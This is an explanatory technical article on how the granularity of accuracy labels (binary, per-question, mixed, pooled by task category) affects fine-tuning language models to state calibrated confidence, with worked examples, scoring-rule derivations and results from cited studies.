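# The granularity of accuracy labels for training language models to state their confidence

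## What is an accuracy label, and which probability does it estimate?

A large language model's wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. One remedy is to have the model state how likely each answer is to be correct. This statement, usually called verbalized confidence, can be a number ("70%") or a phrase ("medium confidence"). Its usefulness depends on calibration, which means that about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct. Good calibration lets a user know which answers to check and lets a program send the doubtful ones to a person.

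A prompt is enough to get such figures from a model. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that the confidences ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude wrote out were typically better calibrated than probabilities estimated by repeatedly sampling the same models. Prompting alone works badly with reasoning models, which write a long chain of steps before they answer. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three open models on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and most were high even for wrong answers.

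Researchers are therefore interested in fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of the wanted behaviour. Each example needs a confidence for the model to imitate. Nobody can look up the correct confidence for an answer, so the trainer has to compute it from graded answers. This computed confidence is called an accuracy label, and its granularity is the number of answers whose grades are averaged to produce it: one answer, several answers to one question, or the answers to a whole group of questions.

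### The training recipe

*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) introduced the method with GPT-3 and a suite of arithmetic problems. The model answers a question, and a grader compares the answer with the correct one. The trainer turns the grades into a label, and fine-tuning makes the model more likely to write this label after its answer.

*Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version in detail. The model wrote ten complete solutions to each training question in GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. A script extracted the final answers and counted how many exactly matched the reference answer, so seven matches gave a label of 70. Each training example consisted of the question, the model's own reasoning and answer, a prompt asking how confident the model was, and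 the label. The training loss covered only the tokens of the confidence statement, so no example directly taught the model a solution. After training, the model answers each question once and writes one confidence number, without repeated sampling.

The values of the labels matter. When Jang and colleagues assigned confidence labels at random and kept the rest of the procedure the same, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters lost about two points of accuracy on GSM8K, and its calibration error rose by 0.05 from about 0.06. This is only one small model on one test set, but it shows that, in this case, practice in writing numbers doesn't account for the whole gain.

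Other versions follow the same general procedure but change the loss. Wang and colleagues draw 50 answers per question and train the model on the confidence text of all of them, but on the reasoning and answer only where the answer was right, so that the model does not learn to repeat its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for each response it generates, involves the same choice of label. The reward shrinks as the stated confidence gets further from a target, and the target is again an average over one or more graded answers.

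### Greedy and sampled answers

At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one, so repeated attempts at a question give the same answer and are either all right or all wrong. A model can instead draw the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after some adjustment. Repeated attempts can then give different answers, and some may be right while others are wrong.

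A label strictly between 0 and 1 can arise in two ways. Jang and colleagues sampled the same question repeatedly, while Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding and averaged over different questions. Lin and colleagues divided the arithmetic problems into sub-tasks by operation, number of digits and number format, drew 100 questions from each, and labeled every question with GPT-3's accuracy on its sub-task. In one example, GPT-3 correctly answers 51 when asked for 7 less than 58, but the label is 44% because that is its accuracy on the sub-task.

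That 44% is GPT-3's accuracy on this kind of question, and GPT-3 could still answer this particular question correctly on every attempt. If the figure had come from sampling this question repeatedly, it would mean that about 44 of 100 attempts at it succeed. The pooled figure would be 44% whether GPT-3 answered every question in the group correctly on 44% of attempts, or answered 44% of the questions correctly every time and the others never.

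Random sampling also means that the quality of one answer can differ from the ability of the model. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the two coincide for a deterministic system, since there is only one answer to grade. They drew 100 answers per question from recent open models, including Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Among the trivia questions on which a single answer from Olmo was wrong, the share of correct answers over repeated attempts ranged from 0 to 1.

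### Two probabilities and a range of labels

The word "confidence" can therefore refer to either of two probabilities. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write them as follows, with x for the question, z for the reasoning, ŷ for the answer, and c = 1 if the answer is correct:

- question-level probability: P(c = 1 | x)
- answer-level probability: P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ)

The question-level probability is the chance that an answer not yet written will be correct. The answer-level probability is the chance that a particular existing answer is correct, and it can take into account anything the reasoning and the answer reveal. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) makes the same distinction between the uncertainty of a query and that of a reasoning path the model has already generated.

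Which of the two is more useful depends on the purpose. Yang and colleagues tried to predict the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a question would succeed. For the model Qwen3-8B on a set of competition mathematics problems, the question-level probability gave a mean squared error of 0.0005, while perfect information about whether one particular answer was right gave 0.15. Someone deciding whether to act on that answer would prefer the perfect information.

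An answer is either right or wrong, so the ideal confidence in a single response is 1 or 0, as Yang and colleagues show. An intermediate value such as 0.7 makes sense only relative to limited information. Suppose a model gives many responses that it cannot tell apart from the question, the reasoning and the answer, and 70% of them are correct. Then 0.7 is the best confidence it can state for any one of them. A binary label, which records 1 or 0 for one answer, is a single noisy observation of that 70%.

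A model trained simply to imitate the binary labels "0%" and "100%" learns to write only those two values. If its chance of being correct is 70%, that figure shows up only in the probability of "100%" as the next token. Lin and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on the labels "True" and "False", and took the probability of the token "True" as the model's confidence. *ConfTuner* (2025) keeps the binary label but changes the loss to a squared error computed from the probabilities of all the permitted confidence values. This loss is lowest when the model gives the highest probability to the value nearest to its true chance of being correct. Averaging the labels before training also avoids the problem, which is one reason why granularity became a choice.

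A per-question label is the share of k sampled answers to one question that were correct, and it estimates the question-level probability. A pooled label is the accuracy of a larger group, which may be a task category, a cluster of similar questions, or a bin of answers with similar confidence scores. When the group's members are different questions, the label estimates the average of their question-level probabilities, which is the chance of answering a random question from the group correctly. A mixed label is a weighted average of the per-question label and the binary label, which Wang and colleagues weight equally by default.

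These labels can differ widely. Suppose a category contains 100 multiplication questions. Twenty are easy, such as "10 x 10", and the model's sampled answer to each is correct with probability 0.95. The other 80 are hard, such as "47 x 83", and the probability for each is 0.20. The expected number of correct answers is 20 × 0.95 + 80 × 0.20 = 19 + 16 = 35, so the category's accuracy is 0.35.

| Label | Answers in the average | Value for "10 x 10" | Value for "47 x 83" |
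|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | the one answer | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| Mixed, equal weights | the one answer, and k answers to the question | 0.975 if right, 0.475 if wrong | 0.60 if right, 0.10 if wrong |
| Per-question | k answers to the question | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Pooled over a cluster of 20 easy and 20 hard questions | answers to 40 questions | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| Pooled over the category | answers to 100 questions | 0.35 | 0.35 |

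The per-question, mixed and pooled values in the table are what very many samples would give. With a small k, the values would scatter around these figures. Greedy decoding would replace each 0.95 and 0.20 with a 1 or a 0, which might change the category's accuracy from 0.35.

Lin and colleagues foresaw the low label in the last row. They give "10 × 10 = 100" as a case where their method could produce too low a confidence, because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong. In the invented category, the label is too low by 0.60 for each easy question and too high by 0.15 for each hard one, and the errors cancel because 20 × 0.60 = 80 × 0.15. The binary, mixed and per-question labels also average 0.35 over all the answers in the category, so a test based only on averages cannot show which granularity is better.

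### Measuring the result

The most common measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), comes close to being such a test. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy of bin b − mean confidence of bin b|

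Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. *Probability is Not Enough* uses 20 bins of equal width, Lin and colleagues use bins with equal numbers of answers, and Tian and colleagues describe a version that squares the gaps, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it is wrong). Lower is better. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

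Suppose a model states 35% after every answer in the invented category. All answers fall into one bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.35, so the ECE is zero. Every correct answer has the same stated confidence as every wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score is 0.35 × 0.65² + 0.65 × 0.35² = 0.2275.

If the model instead states 95% on the easy questions and 20% on the hard ones, the ECE is still zero, since the confidence in each of the two bins matches the accuracy, but the Brier score falls to 0.1375. With one answer per question, the expected counts are 19 correct and 1 wrong among the easy questions and 16 correct and 64 wrong among the hard ones. Of the 35 × 65 = 2,275 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct answer has the higher confidence in 1,216 and the two are tied in 1,043, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. A model that recognized each of its errors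 and stated 0% for wrong answers and 100% for correct ones would have an AUROC of 1, a Brier score of 0 and also an ECE of zero.

In published tests, giving every answer the same confidence can do as well as training a model to state its confidence. Lin and colleagues included a baseline that gave every answer the same probability, fitted on the training questions. On a test set of multiplication and division problems, its calibration error was 8.5 points, against 19.0 for the fine-tuned GPT-3, and the Brier scores were almost equal. A constant is calibrated only while accuracy stays near its training level, and it did much worse than the fine-tuned model on a second test set, where GPT-3's accuracy was far from that level.

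Calibration can improve while discrimination gets worse. On general-knowledge and reasoning questions outside the mathematical training set, the supervised stage of Wang and colleagues lowered the average ECE of Qwen3-8B from 46.9 to 25.5 points, but AUROC also fell, from 65.7 to 61.2 on a scale of 100. Poor calibration is easier to repair afterwards than poor discrimination. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports that rescaling the raw scores with a fitted curve brought the ECE of every method in its comparison to 0.020 or less. The Brier scores still ranged from 0.09 to 0.15, mainly because the methods differed in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. An increasing curve cannot change the order of the scores, so it cannot help separate right answers from wrong ones when a model states the same confidence for all of them.

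The model that states the exact question-level probabilities has a Brier score of 0.1375 rather than 0 only because the score grades single random answers. Yang and colleagues also compute a version that compares the stated confidence with the question-level probability itself, and they prove that the two versions differ by exactly the variance of correctness over repeated answers to the same question. On their version, this model scores 0, and the model that always states 35% scores 0.2275 − 0.1375 = 0.09. This 0.09 is the between-question variance of the category, the average squared distance of the question-level probabilities from 0.35. It is the increase in Brier score from giving all 100 questions the same label.

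## What does a label from a few samples of one question contain?

A trainer can avoid that increase by labeling each question separately, but only to the extent that the labels are accurate. The trainer sees only k graded answers to each question and cannot observe the underlying probabilities, which are 0.95 and 0.20 in the invented category.

If p is the question-level probability, and the k answers are independent draws under the same sampling settings, the per-question label has

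- mean: p
- variance: p(1 − p) / k

So the labels are right on average for any k. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is the typical distance of a single label from p. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many answers.

| Answers per question (k) | Possible labels | Standard error at p = 0.5 | At p = 0.7 | At p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
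| 1 | 0% or 100% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 6 values, 20 points apart | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 11 values, 10 points apart | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 31 values, 3.3 points apart | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 51 values, 2 points apart | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

If a model has a 20% chance of answering "47 x 83" correctly, five sampled answers will all be wrong about a third of the time, which produces a label of 0%. With ten answers, the label still has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

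Labels of exactly 0% and 100% look more certain than they are. If all the sampled answers are correct, using their share of 1 as p in the variance formula gives a variance of zero. Yet a question with p = 0.74 yields ten correct answers out of ten about 5% of the time, and one with p = 0.94 yields fifty out of fifty about as often. Such labels are common. In the training data of Wang and colleagues, who draw 50 answers per question, 61% of the labels were exactly 0 or 1. Their labels are mixed, but a mixed label can only reach 0 or 1 if all the answers to the question got the same grade, so the model solved these questions on every attempt or on none. But questions with p near 0 or 1 also have the smallest sampling error, so the noise in a real training set is usually well below the worst case at p = 0.5.

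A label from a few samples also counts lucky guesses as correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picks integers at random is right about three times in four. A label of 75% would correctly predict its success rate, even if the model doesn't know what a composite number is.

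### Correctness or agreement

Grading requires a reference answer. Without one, a trainer can still measure self-consistency, the share of sampled answers that agree with each other. This is easy to confuse with accuracy, but a model that gives the same wrong answer in nine of ten attempts and the right answer once has 90% self-consistency and 10% accuracy.

Jang and colleagues' labels measure correctness, since each is the share of ten sampled answers that match the reference answer. The method therefore needs questions with known answers, and its results are not evidence for training on agreement alone. Their description of the labels as "obtained through consistency across sampled answers" can be misread as meaning that the labels measure agreement among the answers.

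### Proper scoring rules

Training compares the model's output with the label through a loss function, and the choice of loss decides what becomes of the noise.

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a stated confidence c once the outcome y is known, with y = 1 for a correct answer and y = 0 for a wrong one. The rule is proper if, whatever the true probability p, the expected penalty is lowest at c = p. It is strictly proper if no other value of c does equally well. Squared error is strictly proper:

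expected (c − y)² = p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on c, and (c − p)² is zero only at c = p. For p = 0.7, the expected squared error is 0.21 for a stated confidence of 70%, 0.22 for 80% and 0.30 for 100%. The absolute difference between c and y is not a proper scoring rule. At the same p, its expected value is 0.42 for a confidence of 70% and 0.30 for 100%, so the overconfident statement gets the lower error.

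A model can thus learn to state 70% from labels that are all 0 or 1. Averaging several outcomes into one label makes the training signal steadier but does not change the confidence it favors. Wang and colleagues define the loss for a fractional label t as t times the loss for a correct answer plus (1 − t) times the loss for a wrong one. This is linear in t, so the expected loss depends only on the mean of the labels, which is p for every k. They prove the result for mixed labels, and per-question and binary labels are the two extreme cases of their formula.

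The guarantee of a proper scoring rule applies to an average over many examples. A large model can memorize the label that each training question happened to receive, and the scoring rule does not prevent this.

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic relied on this averaging in 2022. They trained a model to predict "P(IK)", the probability that it knows the answer to a question, before it writes an answer. For each question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were correct, the training set received 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". They attached an extra output to the model that gave the prediction, c, as a single number, and fine-tuned the whole model together with it. They used the logarithmic loss, which is −log c for an "I know" copy and −log(1 − c) for an "I don't know" copy. This loss is also strictly proper, so its total over the 30 copies is lowest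 at c = 20/30. Because the labels were noisy, they found it important to use a larger batch than usual, 7,680 examples per update.

The predictor worked well on questions like those it was trained on. A 52-billion-parameter model trained only on trivia questions reached an AUROC of 0.864 on held-out trivia questions but only 0.624 on GSM8K word problems. Adding arithmetic, word completion and Python programming to the training data raised the GSM8K figure to 0.752. These values measure how well the predictor separates questions that the model answers correctly more than half the time from the rest, so they are not comparable with an AUROC over single answers.

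Kadavath and colleagues also checked whether the predictor had learned anything specific to its own model. They compared models A and B, which had the same architecture but different pretraining data. Model A gave an average probability of 0.463 to questions that only A answered correctly and 0.408 to questions that only B answered correctly. Model B gave 0.477 to the questions only B answered correctly and 0.409 to those only A did. A gap of only about six points suggests that much of what a model learns from such labels is how hard a question is for models in general.

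They had also considered a text version, in which the model would write its confidence as 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%. They hoped that putting examples in the prompt would help this version carry over to new kinds of questions, but they saw no major gains in early experiments and dropped it.

### What training on the text of a label teaches

Most later work on verbalized confidence, including that of Jang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, trains models on text. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the label's tokens. This loss treats "70%" as a string of characters, no closer to "80%" than to "10%".

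*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) derives that minimizing cross-entropy makes the model's output distribution match that of the training data. Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, point out that cross-entropy is itself a strictly proper loss. However, the probabilities it recovers are those of the label strings, so with binary labels and p = 0.7, the model writes "100%" with probability 0.7 and "0%" otherwise. Models can learn such distributions in practice. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) reports that language models trained on numbers written as text could reproduce a variety of distributions, sometimes better than common purpose-built alternatives.

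The model has the right information up to this point. Greedy decoding then discards most of that information, because for a short number it usually picks the most common label.

If a large set of questions look alike to the model and each has p = 0.7, the number of correct answers among k samples of a question follows the binomial distribution. With k = 5, the labels 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% have probabilities 0.002, 0.028, 0.132, 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168. The most common label is 80%, although the true figure is 70%. The table gives the corresponding results for other values of k, assuming the model has learned the label distribution perfectly. The last two columns use the squared-error formula above. If the model instead draws its stated confidence at random from the learned distribution, the variance of the labels adds to the score.

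| k | Most common label | Its share of all labels | Brier score when the model states the most common label | Brier score when it draws a label at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 70% | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 70% | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The best possible score here is 0.21. A model trained on labels from ten samples reaches it with greedy decoding, even though only about a quarter of the labels are exactly 70%.

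The most common label equals p when p = 0.7 and k = 10. In general, it is (k + 1)p rounded down to a whole number and divided by k, with a maximum of 100%. It differs from p by less than 1/k. The errors tend to push confidence toward the extremes. With five samples, a perfectly trained model states 100% for every p above 5/6, and with ten samples, it does so for every p above 10/11.

A larger k solves the problem only if questions that look alike to the model have the same p. Suppose that, of 100 questions that look alike, 70 have p = 1 and 30 have p = 0. Every per-question label is then 0% or 100%, even with a thousand samples per question, and greedy decoding produces "100%" after every answer. The labels vary because the questions differ in ways the model can't detect.

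This is a practical concern because 61% of the labels in Wang and colleagues' data are 0 or 1. They expected training on the raw pool to concentrate the model's stated confidence at those two values, so they drew equal numbers of responses for each label value. In the example with 70 easy and 30 impossible questions, however, such balancing would use as many labels of 0% as of 100% and lower their mean from 70% to 50%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that balancing departs from the distribution their proof assumes, but they report comparable calibration with and without it.

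Jang and colleagues found that plain text training with k = 10 can still work well. They trained on about 750 questions, a tenth of the GSM8K training set. They did not train on ARC-Challenge (science questions) or MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems), which appear in the table below.

| Model | Test set | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | GSM8K | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
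| Llama, 3 billion parameters | ARC-Challenge | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | MATH-500 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | GSM8K | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | ARC-Challenge | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Calibration and discrimination both improved in every case, except that discrimination did not improve for Qwen on MATH-500. All the experiments used k = 10 samples, so they don't show whether five would have been enough or thirty would have done better.

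Training also changed the answers. Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 41% to 57%, and its responses became about a third longer. On GSM8K, the share of responses in which it checked its own work rose from less than 1.5% to about 20%. Jang and colleagues present this as a benefit, and it is one for the user. But the trainer measured the labels before fine-tuning, so they become too low wherever fine-tuning makes the model better, and taking more samples from the old model doesn't correct that.

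### Averaging over the confidence tokens

The information that greedy decoding discards is still there in the token probabilities. A program can multiply each possible confidence by its probability and add up the results. For the questions with p = 0.7 and binary labels, this gives 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 0% = 70%. With k = 5 the sum is

0.002 × 0 + 0.028 × 20 + 0.132 × 40 + 0.309 × 60 + 0.360 × 80 + 0.168 × 100 ≈ 70

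and the result is the same for any k. It is also 70% for the mixture of 70 easy and 30 impossible questions. Lin and colleagues did the equivalent for binary labels when they used the probability of the token "True" as the confidence.

Lukasik and colleagues make the general argument that the best output depends on how error is measured. It is the most likely output if only an exact match counts, the mean of the model's distribution under squared error, and the median under absolute error. Suppose a model gives a product review one star with probability 0.3, three stars with probability 0.3 and five stars with probability 0.4. Greedy decoding returns five, the median is three and the mean is 3.2.

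One test of averaging used a task where models rate the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. Averaging 16 sampled ratings from a small model in Google's PaLM-2 family lowered the typical error from 0.685 with greedy decoding to 0.649, and raised a ranking measure similar to AUROC from 0.895 to 0.953. The typical error of the largest PaLM-2 model tested fell less, from 0.628 to 0.610. The task did not involve confidence, so these results support the principle but don't show how much averaging would improve a model trained to state its confidence.

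Averaging requires either the token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold, or repeated sampling of the confidence statement. It also replaces the number the model wrote in its reply. The learned probabilities may also be too concentrated to be useful. *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024) averaged over ratings of summaries and had to flatten the distribution strongly to get smoothly varying scores.

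### Putting the squared error into the training loss

The alternative is to change the training so that the most likely token is already the right one, as *ConfTuner* does with binary labels. After the model's answer, the method reads off the probabilities q of all the permitted confidence values v, for example 0%, 1% and so on up to 100%, rescaled to sum to 1. The loss, called the tokenized Brier score, is the squared error averaged over these values:

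loss = Σ q_i (y − v_i)²

The expected loss is the average of the expected penalties for the individual confidence values, weighted by the probabilities q. The expected penalty for stating v is p(1 − p) + (v − p)², which is smallest for the permitted value nearest to p. A weighted average is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest item, so the expected loss is lowest when all the probability is on the permitted value nearest to p.

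The difference from text training is clearest if one splits the loss into two parts, where m is the mean of the model's confidence distribution:

Σ q_i (y − v_i)² = (y − m)² + Σ q_i (v_i − m)²

The first part is the squared error of the averaged confidence, and the second penalizes spread. For the questions with p = 0.7, text training on binary labels produces a distribution with 0.7 on "100%" and 0.3 on "0%", which has an expected loss of 0.42. The expected loss is 0.30 with all the probability on "100%" and 0.21 with all of it on "70%". When all the probability is on one value, greedy decoding and averaging give the same confidence.

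The training set had one response to each of 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that usually take several steps to answer. *ConfTuner* reports that SaySelf, an earlier method that derives confidence from the consistency of many responses, needed 100 responses to each of 90,000 questions. The table shows averages over HotpotQA and four test sets not used in training.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
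|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

The individual results behind these averages vary widely. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen, leaving Qwen badly overconfident on the kind of question it was trained on. The choice of training questions also mattered, as Llama's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23 after training on GSM8K instead. Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA also fell slightly, from 36% to 33%.

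When the original Llama model was asked whether its own answer was true, the probability it gave to "True" had an average AUROC of 0.669 and an ECE of 0.343. After fine-tuning with ConfTuner, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.674 and an ECE of 0.108. Most of the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was apparently in the model already, and fine-tuning taught it to state numbers that better matched its accuracy. The competing trained methods had worse average ECE and AUROC on all three models, but they differ from ConfTuner in their labels and training data as well as in the loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

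Reinforcement learning can optimize the same objective by sampling one confidence at a time. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 2c − c² for a correct answer with stated confidence c, and −c² for a wrong one. Both rewards equal y − (c − y)², where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so for a given answer the confidence affects the reward only through the squared error. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy hardly changed (from 34.5% to 35.8%). A model that always stated 35.8% would have a Brier score of 0.230, so training on single outcomes taught the model more than its average accuracy.

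Squared error gives a weak training signal when the model starts out putting nearly all its probability on one confidence value. Wang and colleagues show that if a single value has probability 1 − ε, the total expected gradient on the scores behind the confidence values is at most 2ε. A model that writes "95%" in 99 of 100 cases therefore gets almost no push toward other values, however wrong 95% may be. They derive the bound for reinforcement learning, but it also applies to the expected gradient of ConfTuner's loss, which has the same form. Learning is still possible, since Ministral's ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.68 to 0.10 with that loss.

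Training with cross-entropy on the label text changes the model most when it gives the label a low probability. Wang and colleagues therefore use it first, to spread the model's stated confidence over the whole scale, and then apply a squared-error reward. On their mathematics test sets, reinforcement learning with the same reward that Guo and colleagues use gave an average ECE of 14.5 points when it started from the original model and 8.6 points when it started from the model already trained on the label text.

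## What does a model learn from labels averaged over a task category?

A trainer can also make a label less noisy by averaging over different questions, with only one answer to each. Lin and colleagues did this with GPT-3 in 2022, using categories of arithmetic problems they defined in advance.

### How the category labels were built

The CalibratedMath test suite has 21 arithmetic tasks, such as addition, rounding, finding remainders and naming a prime number below some limit. A program generates the questions and checks the answers, so questions are unlimited and grading is exact. The training tasks, called Add-subtract, all rely on addition or subtraction and have one correct answer per question. The other tasks were used only for testing.

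The training tasks are divided into 109 sub-tasks. Plain addition alone has 24, which differ in the number of digits and the number format ("1000" or "1,000"). Lin and colleagues took 100 greedy answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 for each sub-task, which gave about 10,000 training examples. They labeled each example with GPT-3's accuracy on its sub-task.

The standard error of a sub-task's label is √(p(1 − p)/100), where p is the sub-task's true accuracy. It is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 5 percentage points, and is about 4 points at 21%, the median accuracy of the training sub-tasks. A per-question label would need 100 answers to a single question to be as precise, whereas with sub-task labels, 100 answers are enough to label 100 training examples.

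The 100 examples also share any error in the label. If a sub-task's label is 5 points too high, training on more of the examples doesn't average the error away. Binary labels computed from the same 100 grades would have the same mean and therefore the same error, so pooling adds no information about the category's accuracy. Its advantage, as with any averaged label, is that a model trained on text can learn to write an intermediate value.

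Pooling does remove information about individual answers. Because the answers are decoded greedily, all the variation in a sub-task is between questions. The grades in a sub-task have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is ten times the standard error of the label. At p = 0.44, the standard deviation is about 50 percentage points and the standard error about 5. The variation that pooling removes is therefore much larger than the sampling noise it avoids.

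Lin and colleagues foresaw a low label for "10 × 10 = 100". The label would be low because grouping questions by operation and number of digits puts "10 × 10" in the same category as "47 × 83", even though its zeros make it easier. Grading a thousand questions instead of a hundred would estimate the category's average more precisely, but that average would still be unsuitable for "10 × 10". Splitting the category would help, but somebody would have to know beforehand what makes a multiplication easy for GPT-3.

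Lin and colleagues accepted these labels as good enough. They considered reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule more principled, but supervised training was easier to set up through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In slides about the work, they call the category's accuracy a "proxy objective" because they score the trained model on whether each individual answer is correct.

### Results on two new sets of questions

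Lin and colleagues tested the trained model on kinds of questions that it had not been trained on. Multiply-divide contains multiplication, division, percentages and similar tasks, which are slightly harder for GPT-3 than the training tasks. Multi-answer contains questions with several correct answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100", and is much easier for GPT-3, with a median accuracy of 65% across its sub-tasks. GPT-3's answers stayed fixed, so only its stated confidence could improve.

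They compared the pooled labels with binary labels for the same questions and answers. The binary version, which they call the "indirect logit", takes the probability of "True" as the confidence. Another comparison, the "answer logit", needs no training and uses the normalized probability that GPT-3 gives to its own answer. They also tested pooled labels with five words instead of percentages, each word covering a range of 20 percentage points.

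The table gives the results with both measures multiplied by 100. Lower is better.

| Confidence | Label | Multi-answer: Brier score | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier score | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | Pooled | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Written word | Pooled | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Probability of "True" | Binary | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
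| Probability of the answer | None | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Constant fitted on Add-subtract | None | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

With written numbers, the pooled labels did much better than the binary labels on Multi-answer and worse on Multiply-divide. The untrained answer probability had the best Brier score on Multiply-divide, so neither kind of training helped there. That probability did worst on Multi-answer, where a model that can produce many correct answers has to divide its probability among them.

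The constant baseline is a weak opponent on Multi-answer because its value comes from harder questions. A fairer opponent is the best constant for each test set, and its score follows from the table. If a constant c meets a test set with accuracy a, its calibration error is |c − a| and its Brier score is a(1 − a) + (c − a)². Subtracting the squared calibration error leaves a(1 − a), the score of a constant fitted to the test set itself:

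- Multi-answer: 0.341 − 0.311² = 0.244
- Multiply-divide: 0.153 − 0.085² = 0.146

The model that learned to write numbers from pooled labels beats this constant on Multi-answer (0.220), so its good result there is not only due to a lucky average level of confidence. It does not beat the constant on Multiply-divide (0.155). With binary labels, the model beats the constant on Multiply-divide (0.117) but not on Multi-answer (0.337).

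Lin and colleagues also swapped the arithmetic sets, training on Multiply-divide and testing on Add-subtract and Multi-answer. Pooled labels with written numbers scored 17.0 on Add-subtract, against 17.3 for binary labels and 20.1 for the constant. On Multi-answer they scored 36.3, against 43.9 and 40.1. The pooled labels had the best (lowest) score on both test sets this time, though their lead over binary labels on Add-subtract is too small to mean much.

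### Differences other than granularity

The advantage of coarse labels on Multi-answer may come partly from the form of the output, since one model writes its confidence as text and the other's confidence is the probability of a single token. The table shows that form can matter. The pooled labels with words and with numbers come from the same averages, yet their Brier scores differ by 7.0 points on Multi-answer and 2.8 points on Multiply-divide. The gaps between pooled numbers and binary labels on these tasks are 11.7 and 3.8 points.

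Greedy decoding of the confidence seems to matter less. When Lin and colleagues instead averaged the numbers the model could write, weighted by their token probabilities, the Brier score improved only from 22.0 to 21.5 on Multi-answer and from 15.5 to 15.0 on Multiply-divide. Such a small gain is plausible with pooled labels, since similar questions mostly share one label and the model has little spread to average over.

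Much of the gap between pooled and binary labels also reflects the general level of confidence. The binary-label model was very underconfident on Multi-answer. If we ignore differences within bins, replacing the confidence in each bin with that bin's accuracy lowers the Brier score by at least the square of the calibration error. The binary-label model's score would then fall from 0.337 to 0.337 − 0.384² ≈ 0.19 or less, and the pooled-label model's from 0.220 to 0.220 − 0.164² ≈ 0.19 or less. On Multiply-divide, the corresponding upper limits are about 0.11 for binary labels and 0.12 for pooled labels.

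These upper limits show that the binary-label model's poor score on Multi-answer came mostly from confidence that was too low overall. Because they are only upper limits, they can't establish that the two models separated right from wrong answers equally well. AUROC would have compared that ability directly, but Lin and colleagues measured only the Brier score and calibration error.

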